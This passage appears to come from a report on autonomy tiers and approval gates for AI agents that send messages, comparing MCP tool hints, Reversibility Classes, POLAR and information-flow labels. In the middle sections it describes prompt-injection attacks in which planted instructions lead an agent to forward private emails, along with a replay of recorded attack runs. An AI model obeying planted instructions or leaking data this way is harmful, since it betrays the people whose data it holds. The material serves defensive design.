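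Knight's account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million position limit, which could have worked as a circuit breaker, but Knight hadn't linked it to any automatic control. The unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion. At an even pace over 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving its routing program with those entering it. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

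A circuit breaker needs a limit that normal work rarely reaches. If the limit is too low, the breaker also halts good orders, and staff may raise the limit until the breaker no longer protects them. Stopping one system can also trigger others. If the wholesaler's order system shuts down, a customer's software may automatically send the same order to a rival.

### Loop detection and idempotency keys

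*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proves that a certain kind of cascade must end. In its system, each tool has a trust score, and when one tool becomes unreliable, the tools connected to it lose points as well. Three features keep this under control:

- A list of tools already processed, so that the cascade never handles the same tool twice.
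- A maximum number of steps.
- A factor below 1 that reduces the penalty at each step. With a factor of 0.5, a base penalty of 40 points falls to 20 at the first step, 10 at the second and 5 at the third.

The first two features also work for messages and orders. The third mostly doesn't, because a program can't place half an order each time it responds to another program. The proof also assumes that one system runs the whole cascade. If the cascade crossed several companies, each participant would have to pass on the step count, and one that reset it to zero would let the loop continue.

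Automatic email replies can carry a hidden marker so that other auto-reply programs ignore them, which prevents some reply loops. An agent that writes from an ordinary mailbox may not add the marker, and its replies may look just like a person's. Comparing the text of messages won't reliably catch a loop either, since a language model rarely words two replies the same way. A task number that stays with the conversation is a more dependable way to detect one.

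An idempotency key, the kind of reference number that lets a bank ignore a duplicate payment request, prevents a different kind of repetition. Duplicates are common in cascades because many notification services resend a message if they get no acknowledgement. If the customer's purchasing software receives the wholesaler's quote twice, it may order 1,000 units instead of 500. A key made from the quote's number would let the wholesaler recognise the second order as a duplicate. The key has to come from the original event so that the agent can't make up a new one for each attempt, as the agent that paid Bob twice did.

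A key doesn't check whether an order is correct, so the wholesaler would still have one order at $12. A key also wouldn't have been enough for Knight, because its program was supposed to split each customer's order into several smaller ones. Knight needed a running total of shares for each customer order, which the missing counter had provided.

### Origin labels

An origin label records where information came from and what a system has derived from it. Suppose the customer's software stores the $12 price with the label "automated quote, unconfirmed". When the wholesaler sends a correction, the customer can find the purchase order and the catalogue price that depended on the quote. Without the label, somebody has to search for them and will probably miss something. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep activity logs for a similar reason, so that investigators can reconstruct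 what led to an incident.

Labels also help prevent false confirmation. If three agents report the same price, labels can show that all three got it from one email, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how errors spread through messages, shared memory and searchable document stores, and how repetition makes them seem better supported. It recommends tracking where information came from and having agents check one another's claims.

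Xie and colleagues built a defence of this kind. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that match and sends conflicting ones back to the agent that wrote them. Depending on its setting, it either checks uncertain claims or forwards them with a warning. To avoid creating a loop of its own, it limits how often an agent may rewrite a message, then leaves out any claim that still conflicts. When the researchers planted false claims, the defence kept them out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs on average. The strictest setting used nearly three times as many tokens per usable result as the lightest.

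Detecting bad claims helped little unless the system could also block them. With detection alone, only 3.1% of runs ended with a clean result, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Knight's 97 emails also reported a problem without stopping it.

Labels work best when one operator controls every agent. When a message passes between companies, its label is kept only if each system preserves it, and the label is lost if someone retypes a price from the message into a spreadsheet. A dishonest sender can also attach a false label.

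### Human checks at ownership boundaries

An ownership boundary is a point where an output passes from systems one organisation controls to systems another controls. The first organisation can pause triggers, read logs and repair records in its own systems, but once the output has crossed the boundary, it has to ask somebody else to do those things. A person's time is therefore generally better spent checking outputs at the boundary than at an internal step.

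The branching model gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose each wrong action triggers 1.5 more on average (*m* = 1.5), and half of those cross a boundary, making 0.75 internal and 0.75 external. If reviewers stop 80% of the external actions, 0.15 get through, and *m* falls to 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9. The cascade then ends after about ten actions on average instead of continuing to grow. If reviewers stop only half, *m* is 1.125 and the cascade can still grow without limit.

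Where a check happens matters as much as how accurate it is. If a clerk at the wholesaler has to approve every order above $5,000, the clerk can catch the $6,000 order before the wholesaler confirms it or buys more stock. But the customer's catalogue program may already have published a price based on the $12 quote, without waiting for the confirmation. To prevent that, the wholesaler would have to check the quote before sending it, or the customer would have to check incoming prices before its software uses them. The customer has good reason to do this, because another company's mistake could otherwise set its prices.

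## How current schemes classify outbound actions

A check at an ownership boundary works only if the software can identify which actions cross it. Most autonomy tiers rely on labels assigned to each tool beforehand, such as "read-only" or "irreversible". Current schemes differ in how they label sending an email.

### Tool hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called a server offers tools, such as "search files" or "send email", and the agent's software, called the client, uses them. The server can attach four true-or-false hints to each tool. MCP's reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* defines these hints and gives the value a client should assume when one is missing.

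| Hint | If true | If false | If missing, assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | The tool can change things | False |
| Destructive | The tool can make destructive changes | The tool only adds things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call has no further effect | Repeating a call may have further effects | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with an unpredictable range of outside entities, as web search does | The tool works in a closed setting, such as the agent's own memory | True |

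Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) gives the example of an agent about to clean up old files. The delete tool has the destructive hint, so the client lists the files and waits for the user to confirm. If a trusted server marks a tool as read-only, the client may run it without asking.

Sending an email adds one message to the recipient's inbox and another to the sender's sent folder, without deleting or overwriting anything. Under the protocol's definition, an email tool's destructive hint should therefore be false, and the blog advises developers to set it that way for any operation that only adds. A gate that checks only the destructive hint would stop the wholesaler's agent from deleting an old draft but let it send the $12 quote.

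A developer who leaves the hints out may give the user more protection, because a client that follows the defaults treats the tool as destructive and prompts the user for confirmation. Correctly marking the tool as non-destructive removes that prompt.

The other hints can catch the email. A gate could require confirmation for every tool that isn't read-only, but that would include tools for private notes and unsent drafts. Requiring it only for tools that are both open-world and not read-only would be more selective, if developers agreed on what counts as the outside world. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, "external" could mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* let developers set the open-world hint to false for a tool confined to a private workspace, even if another company hosts it. That is reasonable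 for a team's notes, but a chat workspace may include people from a supplier or a client.

OpenAI's pages also define the destructive hint inconsistently. The guidelines extend it to "irreversible sends or transactions" and add that being able to undo an action doesn't by itself justify setting the hint to false. OpenAI's *Reference* for app developers applies the hint only to tools that may delete or overwrite user data. A developer following the reference would mark an email tool as non-destructive, while one following the guidelines would probably mark it as destructive. ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm either way, because the reference applies the open-world hint to tools that publish content or reach outside the user's account. But the same tool could behave differently in another client that checks only the destructive hint.

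The two pages also seem to differ on web searches. The reference limits the read-only hint to tools that don't send data outside ChatGPT, which would exclude a search because the query goes to another company. But the guidelines explicitly allow a read-only web search.

Hints would not be a safeguard even if they were clearly defined. A dishonest server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only, so clients should not rely on hints from servers they don't trust. Hints also describe only one tool at a time, and tools can be riskier in combination. A tool that searches a user's email is fairly safe alone, but an agent that can also read web pages and send messages might follow instructions planted in a page and forward the emails it finds.

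Developers have proposed new hints, including some about data sensitivity. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for the July revision lists no change to the existing four. An interest group set up by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project is considering whether those four are adequate, but it can only make recommendations.

### The five Reversibility Classes

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published a scheme that sorts actions by what the principal could do about them afterwards.

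| Class | What it covers | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify the principal |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
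| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the action changes access, credentials, availability or something physical | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. The software that accompanies the scheme is simpler than the table. By default, it prompts for confirmation of every action rated R2 or higher and leaves R0 and R1 to the client's existing rules.

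An action with several effects gets the class of its worst effect, and an unrecognised tool gets R4. A company can lower a class if it documents a reason, such as saving a copy of a file before every edit, but it can't lower the class of an action that still discloses something. Delivering content to an outsider is R4 even if the sender can later delete the message.

Under these rules, a person would have had to approve the wholesaler's $12 quote before it was sent. An email telling a customer that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday would also need approval, because the classes don't measure how much harm an action could do. Waghmare and Sufi intend companies to assess severity separately.

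They also labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, putting 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that have any effect are therefore in R4, the class that an agent may never use alone. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and the counts cover the tools available, not how often agents use them.

### How far the labels agree

To compare their labels with MCP's hints, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and any other open-world tools became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No tool could become R2, because MCP has no hint for compensation.

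The class implied by the hints differed from the draft label for 118 of the 481 tools the researchers could compare. It was stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. Based on the hints, 14 of the 98 comparable tools labelled R4 would be in R0 or R1, where an agent could act without asking.

The hints also put 73 of those 98 tools in R4, but only the open-world hint could put them there. A client that checks only the destructive hint might therefore miss many of them, though the study doesn't report how many.

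Neither set of labels is a reliable answer key. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the draft label for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. The review was not independent, because Sufi co-wrote the scheme and, for 139 of the tools, approved ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches.

The match rate of about 51% is also low because the sample included every tool in R1 and R2, the two smallest classes, where most ratings differed from the draft labels. Weighting each class by its real size would raise the rate to about 74%.

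| Draft label | Tools rated | Same class | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The review mostly confirmed the labels at the two ends of the scale. But it moved 30 of the 31 tools in R1, the only class in which an agent may change something without approval or a budget, to classes where the agent has to ask first. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether an outsider might see a change and who could carry out the recovery.

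### A replay of recorded attacks

A label on a single tool can't distinguish Harrow's search from the student's. The software for the Reversibility Classes therefore includes a session guard, which tracks whether the agent has read any data. If it has, the guard raises the class to R4 for any later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the guard on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from two public benchmarks that simulate office work, banking, travel and customer service. Of these runs, 949 included malicious instructions planted for the agent to find. The researchers marked each point where a rule would have paused the run for approval.

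| Rule | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about anything that writes (the read/write rule) | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard that treats web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard caught 11 more attacks than the read/write rule and made only nine more requests overall, an increase of 0.5%. All 11 attacks were in a simulated Slack workspace, and the guard caught them only because it treated a web visit as a possible leak. In the benign Slack runs, the guard made 47 requests, 38% more than the read/write rule's 34. It made four fewer in other office tasks, and the two rules tied in all the banking, travel and customer-service runs. A company whose agents browse the web and post in chat channels should probably expect a much larger increase than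 0.5%.

The figure of 29 also excludes 18 of the 47 runs in which the planted instructions achieved their goal, because the researchers could not link those 18 to a particular action. The replay shows only where the guard would have asked for approval. Someone might have approved the harmful action anyway, and a refusal might have changed what the agent did next.

### A calendar change that emails the guests

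Suppose an agent moves a meeting from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m., and the calendar program automatically emails the guests, including a client. The principal knows the old time and can move the meeting back. Under the scheme's current convention, an action that notifies people only incidentally gets the class of the underlying change. Moving the meeting would be R1, so the agent could do it first and notify the principal afterwards. A message from the agent to the client saying "The meeting is now at 4 p.m." would be R4.

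The client learns the same thing in both cases and may change a train ticket because of it. Moving the meeting back to its original time restores the calendar and sends the client a second email, but it doesn't restore the ticket. The convention also fits badly with the scheme's definition of R1, which requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

The convention is practical because shared software notifies somebody about almost everything, including comments, edits and finished tasks. If every notification counted as a disclosure, an agent would need approval to correct a typo in a shared task list. Most of these notifications also go to colleagues, who can easily ask what happened.

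But an agent can put a message into a notification. If it writes "we can go up to $50,000 a year" in the description of a meeting with a landlord, the calendar program may email the company's negotiating limit to the landlord. Few people would call that disclosure incidental, even though the agent used the same tool as for an ordinary invitation. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the line between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance. Whether any guest works outside the company seems a better test than whether the agent meant to send an email.

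### POLAR's graded score

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score from 0 to 1. For each tool that can change something, a person writes down how to reverse its effects and gives that entry a weight *w* of up to 1, which reflects how confident they are in it. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for reversing steps that fit the current state of the system. It then scores them:

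- An exact inverse scores *w*.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* is a preset figure for something like a cancellation fee.
- An action that irreversibly uses something up, or has a side effect outside the system, scores 0.

A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step. In the main tests, POLAR refused anything below 0.80.

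Suppose an agent plans to book a flight, and the entry for cancelling it has a weight of 0.95. With a loss of 0.1, the booking scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and POLAR allows it. With a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.76, and POLAR blocks it. If the plan also includes an email to someone outside, the whole plan scores 0, however easy the flight is to cancel.

So the score distinguishes finely between bookings but not at all between messages. A meeting reminder, the $12 quote and the leaked spreadsheet would all score 0. Because only the weakest step counts, sending 50 spreadsheets would also score the same as sending one.

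Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six small and mid-sized models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Four models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five of the six got worse at retail. The largest drop was from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure whether the agent completed its task correctly, not how much harm POLAR prevented. Some of the gains may simply come from weak agents taking fewer actions.

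### Four types of action

Zhai and colleagues classify actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. They call an action idempotent if it changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file or fetching a web page.

Their label for a sent email, "compensable", is more lenient than R4 or a score of 0 because their scheme is meant to assess whether an agent can still satisfy a user who changes the instructions halfway through a task. If the user moves a party from Friday to Saturday, a second email to the guests may be all the user needs. The classification doesn't consider whether a guest has already paid a babysitter for Friday. The label is therefore useful for planning, but risky as a basis for deciding how much autonomy to give an agent. A company that treated every compensable action as R2 could let an agent send emails without asking, as long as it stayed within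 a budget.

Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They conclude that a run of *n* steps should contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that are hard or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses the average hard-to-undo tool at least as often as the average other tool. For example, if an agent has three tools for reading files and one for sending email, ρ is 0.75, and a 100-step run should contain at least 25 emails on average. But the agent could easily read files 99 times and send one email.

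The schemes give quite different results for the same four actions:

| Action | MCP hints | Reversibility Classes | POLAR | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing a customer | Open-world, not read-only, not destructive | R4 | 0 | Compensable |
| Fetching a web page | Open-world, read-only | R0, or R4 if the session guard steps in | Not scored | Idempotent |
| Making a booking that the agent can cancel for a known fee | Open-world, not read-only, not destructive | R2 | Usually between 0 and 1 | Compensable |
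| Deleting the only copy of a file | Destructive | R4 | 0 | Irreversible |

Neither MCP's hints nor the four types can distinguish the email from the booking. The Reversibility Classes and POLAR can, but they treat nearly all emails alike.

### Anthropic's 0.8% estimate

Although many tools can do something irreversible, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. Claude classified each call separately and judged about 8,000 to be irreversible.

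In Waghmare and Sufi's collection, 21% of tools are in R4. The two figures are compatible because one counts tools and the other counts uses. For example, an agent may have an email tool but call it only once after reading 100 files.

Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering. Long coding jobs also count for more than short jobs of other kinds because they involve more calls. Suppose a coding agent makes 195 calls and sends nothing, while a sales agent makes five calls, the last of which emails a customer. Only 0.5% of all the calls are irreversible, but 20% of the sales agent's calls are, and half of the jobs include an irreversible action.

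The kind of work makes a large difference. In the benign runs of the replay, most of which simulated customer service, the session guard would have flagged 22% of calls for confirmation. It also flags actions that someone could compensate for, so the 22% isn't an estimate of irreversible actions, but it suggests that a company shouldn't apply the 0.8% to a customer-service agent.

The chance of making an irreversible call also grows with the length of the job. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a 50-call job would have a 33% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992^50). Irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so fewer jobs would include any, but some would include several.

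Judging calls separately can miss effects that depend on what happens later. Claude could see the instructions and conversation that led to a call, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link calls from the public interface into whole sessions. Merging a code change looks reversible unless the judge knows that another program will immediately release it to customers. The company that gave two journalists its design team's average salary disclosed one person's pay only because the two answers could be combined. Harrow's search for Pell Dairy's accounts might well be classified as ordinary reading, although the query could reveal the planned bid.

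Because irreversible actions are rare in the sample, even small classification errors could change the estimate a lot. For example, if Claude recognised 70% of the irreversible calls and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others, the true share would be about 0.4%. If it recognised only 30% and wrongly flagged 0.1%, the true share would be about 2.3%. These error rates are hypothetical. Anthropic checked its classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the customers' data directly.

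The count may also include actions that had no real effect, because some calls were probably tests with simulated tools, and a customer's software may have held an email for human review after the agent "sent" it. The sample covers one provider from late 2025 to early 2026, when other industries had only begun to experiment with agents. As agents do more sales and customer-service work, the share of irreversible actions will probably rise.

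Even if the 0.8% figure is exactly right, it weights every irreversible action equally. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 calls a day would take about 80 irreversible actions daily, and the count would be the same whether it sent 80 meeting reminders or 80 copies of the wholesaler's spreadsheet.

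## How autonomy tiers could account for disclosure and reliance

Autonomy tiers could separate the meeting reminders from the spreadsheets if they reflected what a message discloses and what people might do because of it. Researchers, companies and public bodies have proposed four main ways to do this:

- The blanket rule puts every disclosure in the highest tier, so a person has to approve it.
- The graded rule sets the tier by a message's content, its audience and how much people are likely to rely on it.
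- The session rule sets the tier by what the agent has read so far in the session.
- The pre-authorisation rule lets a person approve a limited class of messages or commitments in advance, such as refunds of up to $50.

Official guidance combines several of these. IMDA gives "sending communications" as an example of an irreversible action that might need approval, which is close to the blanket rule, but it also lists graded factors and spending thresholds. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Five Eyes cyber agencies recommend approval where mistakes could have serious consequences. One of their examples is network egress (data leaving an organisation's network), which, read literally, includes every web search. They also recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having designers or operators, not the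 agent, decide when an action needs approval.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a way to work out how much extra caution an irreversible choice deserves. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A government that builds on a wilderness can't restore it later. If it waits a year, it can still build, and it may know more by then about what the wilderness is worth. Building now is therefore justified only if its advantages outweigh the loss of the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher called the value of this chance quasi-option value. Henry showed that planners who ignore it and consider only today's average estimates will choose the irreversible option too often.

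Suppose an agent has written a document that is worth $1,000 to a company if published today and $900 if published tomorrow. There is a 5% chance that it contains something confidential, in which case publishing it causes a net loss of $10,000. A colleague can check it overnight at no cost and will find any problem.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish today | 0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $450 |
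| Publish tomorrow without a check | 0.95 × $900 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $355 |
| Check overnight and publish tomorrow only if the document is clean | 0.95 × $900 = $855 |

Someone who forgot about the check would publish today, because that is worth $95 more than publishing tomorrow. But the check raises the value of waiting from $355 to $855. That $500 increase is the quasi-option value, and it outweighs the $95.

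Waiting has this value only if the company might learn something that changes its decision. A check that found only 19% of problems would be worth 0.19 × $500 = $95, so the company would be no better off waiting. Even with a perfect check, publishing today would be better if the chance of confidential content were below about 1%. Delaying a reply that gives a shop's opening hours has almost no quasi-option value, because the company is unlikely to learn anything overnight that would change the reply.

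Waiting can have irreversible effects too. IMDA suggests denying an action by default when its approvers are unreachable. That is sensible for publishing a blog post, but if a regulatory filing is due at midnight, denying it by default could make the company miss a deadline it can't get back.

### Requiring approval for every disclosure

Waghmare and Sufi apply the blanket rule by putting every intended delivery of content to an outsider in R4, their class for irreversible actions. Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, has a similar default. According to IMDA, it can read local files freely but must ask before fetching anything from the web.

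This rule is attractive because nobody has to judge beforehand how sensitive a message is, a judgment that is easy to get wrong. The company that gave two journalists its design team's average salary would have had to show both answers to a person. The reviewer might still have approved the second answer, but would have had a chance to remember the first.

This would require too many approvals. If a shop's agent answers 300 emails a day and each takes a minute to review, somebody spends five hours a day reading messages about parking and delivery times, and may stop reading carefully. Waghmare and Sufi leave severity to a separate assessment. But if nearly every message has the same label, the company can sort them only by severity, so it is really using the graded rule.

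The blanket rule is more useful as a default for cases nobody has considered, such as a new tool or an unfamiliar recipient. If the rule is wrong in one of those cases, it leads to an unnecessary approval rather than a leak.

### Grading by content, audience and likely reliance

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework lists official communication as a separate capability from ordinary conversation. In official communication, an agent formally represents an organisation to customers, regulators, courts or the media. The recommended controls include human approval for communications on sensitive matters.

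*PrivacyFlow* describes a more detailed form of grading. Its software compares each sensitive item's source and original purpose with where it is about to go, and assesses what the recipient could infer from it. It then sends the message, blocks it or asks the user. When hiding a detail isn't enough, the software would leave out the whole item. For example, a letter to an employer that says "HIV result removed" still reveals that the employee took a test.

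Dayos, a business software company, has used autonomy tiers for its internal IT requests, according to IMDA. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user, subject to an audit every two weeks |
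| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, new releases of live software | Nothing |

Dayos describes every action in its lowest tier as reversible, but that is questionable for access requests. If the agent gives an employee access to the wrong folder, Dayos can remove the access but can't make the employee forget what they read. A company that grades actions only by whether it can undo the change to its own system will miss this disclosure.

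Reliance needs its own grade because it can be high even when a message reveals nothing. "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" and "Your operation on Tuesday is cancelled" might each go to one person who is entitled to the information. A false parcel message wastes the recipient's morning, while a false cancellation may cause a patient to miss an operation. A company can estimate reliance by asking what a sensible recipient would do because of the message, and how much harm that would cause if the message were false. IMDA similarly counts actions as harder to reverse if they lead to a contract or a sale.

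A language model that grades its own messages may repeat the mistakes it made when writing them. If it included a hotel booking because it didn't notice that the booking was private, it may give the message a low grade for the same reason. Companies can reduce this risk by grading on facts that ordinary software can check, such as the recipient's address, the number of recipients, and whether the message contains a price, a date or an attachment. The wholesaler's $12 quote would then need approval because it contains a price, even if no one suspects that the price is wrong.

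### Changing the tier with what the agent has read

Of the four rules, only the session rule is designed to distinguish Harrow's search about Pell Dairy from the student's. Information-flow control applies this rule more precisely than Waghmare and Sufi's session guard because it labels each piece of data and carries that label over to anything the agent derives from the data.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) label each document with a list of who may read it. When an agent combines documents, only people on every list may read the result. Suppose Harrow's directors, lawyers and bank may read its board paper, while its directors, lawyers and analysts may read a market study. After reading both, the agent can write to the directors and lawyers without approval. It needs approval to write to the bank or use an outside search engine.

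These labels can reduce the number of approvals. On simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Kolluri and colleagues found that basic labels cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 compared with asking about every consequential action, and the agent completed just as many tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, has access to the labels and can plan around them. It cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approval than an earlier design, FIDES. The counts assume that a person would approve every request on a successful task, so they measure interruptions, not how well people review.

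The session guard did not reduce approvals in its replay, probably because it had no list of approved destinations and did not record who was allowed to see the data. Once the agent had read anything, the guard treated every outsider as equally risky.

Prudentia also has an exception that lets data leave without approval if no untrusted content, such as an outside web page, influenced the decision to send it. This suits the researchers' aim of stopping attackers who plant instructions. But if Harrow labelled its own board paper as trusted, the agent's first search would need no approval. To prevent accidental disclosure, Harrow would have to remove the exception and check the list of readers every time the agent sends data.

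Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is a coarser rule against the same attacks. An agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent with both the board paper and a web browser has all three, so Harrow would have to split the work between two agents.

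The usual objection to tracking is that restrictions accumulate, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls label explosion. Because nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped a language model's answer, a cautious system gives the answer the restrictions of everything the model has read. Suppose ten people work on a project, and each has an independent 60% chance of being allowed to read each document. After the agent has read five documents, the expected number of people who may read its answer is 10 × 0.6^5, or about 0.8, so almost every message would need approval.

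One remedy is to keep the agent from reading documents until it needs to. Both FIDES and Prudentia can store a document from an untrusted source in a variable, which the agent can pass to a tool without reading the contents. The same method could let an agent forward a signed contract to a lawyer without restricting the agent's later messages. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such methods can slow agents considerably, and that researchers still need sound rules for relaxing labels when it is safe.

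Relaxing a confidentiality label is called declassification, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes as a policy-authorised release of restricted data. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let Prudentia request it. A user can vouch once for an email containing ten tasks instead of approving each one. But whether to release private data depends heavily on the situation, so the researchers thought it better to ask the user about each message. This seems right, because Harrow might be happy to name Pell Dairy to its bank but not to a caterer, even if both messages draw on the same paper.

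Labels also do nothing about reliance. An agent that has read only public pages can still promise a refund or name the wrong price.

### Approving limited classes in advance

A company can also decide in advance what its agent may send. Khoo and colleagues recommend limiting official communications to standard processes with predefined templates. IMDA suggests letting users set an amount above which a purchase needs their approval.

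According to IMDA, Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses such limits for its own payroll. Before each month's run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which records the agent may use, which expenses are eligible and the most it may transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these terms. It also keeps salary figures and bank details from the agent, which can't leak them because it works only with reference codes.

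Setting limits lets a person think carefully once and cap the damage. If an agent may promise refunds of up to $50 and make no more than 20 promises a day, its promises can't cost more than $1,000 a day. The daily limit matters as much as the limit on each refund, because without it an agent stuck in a loop could promise 500 refunds and commit the company to $25,000.

But a message can stay within its limits and still be wrong. "Our price for 500 units is $12 each" would fit any sensible template for a quote, even if the price were wrong. Having approved the template, the wholesaler would also find it harder to argue later that the agent had no authority to quote. Likewise, a transfer limit wouldn't reveal that the agent had swapped two employees' pay.

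A company can close much of this gap by controlling how the template gets its details. The agent could choose the product and quantity, while ordinary software copies the price from the price list. The agent might still choose the wrong product, but it couldn't invent a price of $12. Khoo and colleagues recommend a similar division for transactions, where the agent only proposes them and a separate controller carries them out.

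Approving a destination for one kind of information shouldn't approve it for every other kind. If Harrow put its usual search engine on the session guard's list of approved destinations, the query about Pell Dairy would go out without a check.

### Eight actions under the four rules

The table applies the rules to eight actions that a wholesaler's agent might take. "Alone" means the agent acts without approval, "report" means it acts and then tells its principal, and "ask" means it waits for approval. The session column uses lists of permitted readers without Prudentia's exception. The grades are judgements, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

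| Action | Blanket | Graded | Session | Pre-authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal note | Alone | Alone | Alone if everyone who can open it may read the agent's sources, otherwise ask | Alone |
| Reply with public opening hours | Ask | Alone | Alone, unless the agent has read private files | Alone, from a template |
| Calendar invitation to a client | Ask | Report | Alone if the client may read the agent's sources, otherwise ask | Alone if the client is on a list and the description is standard |
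| Quote for 500 units | Ask | Ask | Alone if the customer may see the prices used, otherwise ask | Alone if the price comes from the price list and the total is below a limit |
| Promise of a $40 refund | Ask | Report | Alone if the agent has read only that customer's order and public terms | Alone, within individual and daily limits |
| Web search containing a client's name | Ask | Ask if the other words reveal something private, otherwise alone | Ask if the name came from a private file | Ask, unless the company has approved this kind of search |
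| Public post | Ask | Ask | Alone if all the agent's sources are public | Ask |
| Regulatory filing | Ask | Ask | Alone if the regulator may read all the agent's sources | Ask |

The rules give different results for the opening hours because they depend on different things. The blanket rule applies because the customer learns something, but the information is public and a mistake would usually do little harm. The session rule can be even harder to justify here, because an agent that read a confidential file an hour earlier has to ask before it tells a customer when the shop closes. Starting a new session for each customer would avoid most of these requests.

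The session rule is too lenient for the quote, because the agent can swap two digits even if the customer is entitled to see every price it used. The rule is also too lenient for the public post. An agent can publish false accusations using only public pages, so a label that tracks confidentiality wouldn't prevent an attack like the one on Scott Shambaugh.

The graded rule works for the web search only if the software treats a search as an outbound action. Even then, a client's name may look harmless until someone considers why the agent is searching for it. If the agent has just read a file of unpaid invoices, a search for the client and "insolvency" reveals to the search company that somebody is worried about that client's finances.

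A regulator has a legal right to the information in a regulatory filing, so confidentiality may hardly matter. But reliance is high, because the regulator may act on the figures and an amended filing doesn't erase the original. The company also has a deadline, so it should arrange approval several days ahead and name a second person who can give it.

A company could combine these rules, starting with graded tiers that session labels can make stricter but never more lenient. Pre-authorisation could then remove the need for approval where approved records supply every important detail and the session labels haven't made the tier stricter. An ordinary quote from the price list would go out at once, but one with an unexpected spreadsheet attached would wait for approval.

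### Whose recovery counts

All these tiers depend on a choice about whose position matters. Waghmare and Sufi judge reversibility by what the principal can do. IMDA takes a similar view when it says an agent can easily reschedule a wrongly booked meeting, but that view leaves out what the guests may have spent on travel.

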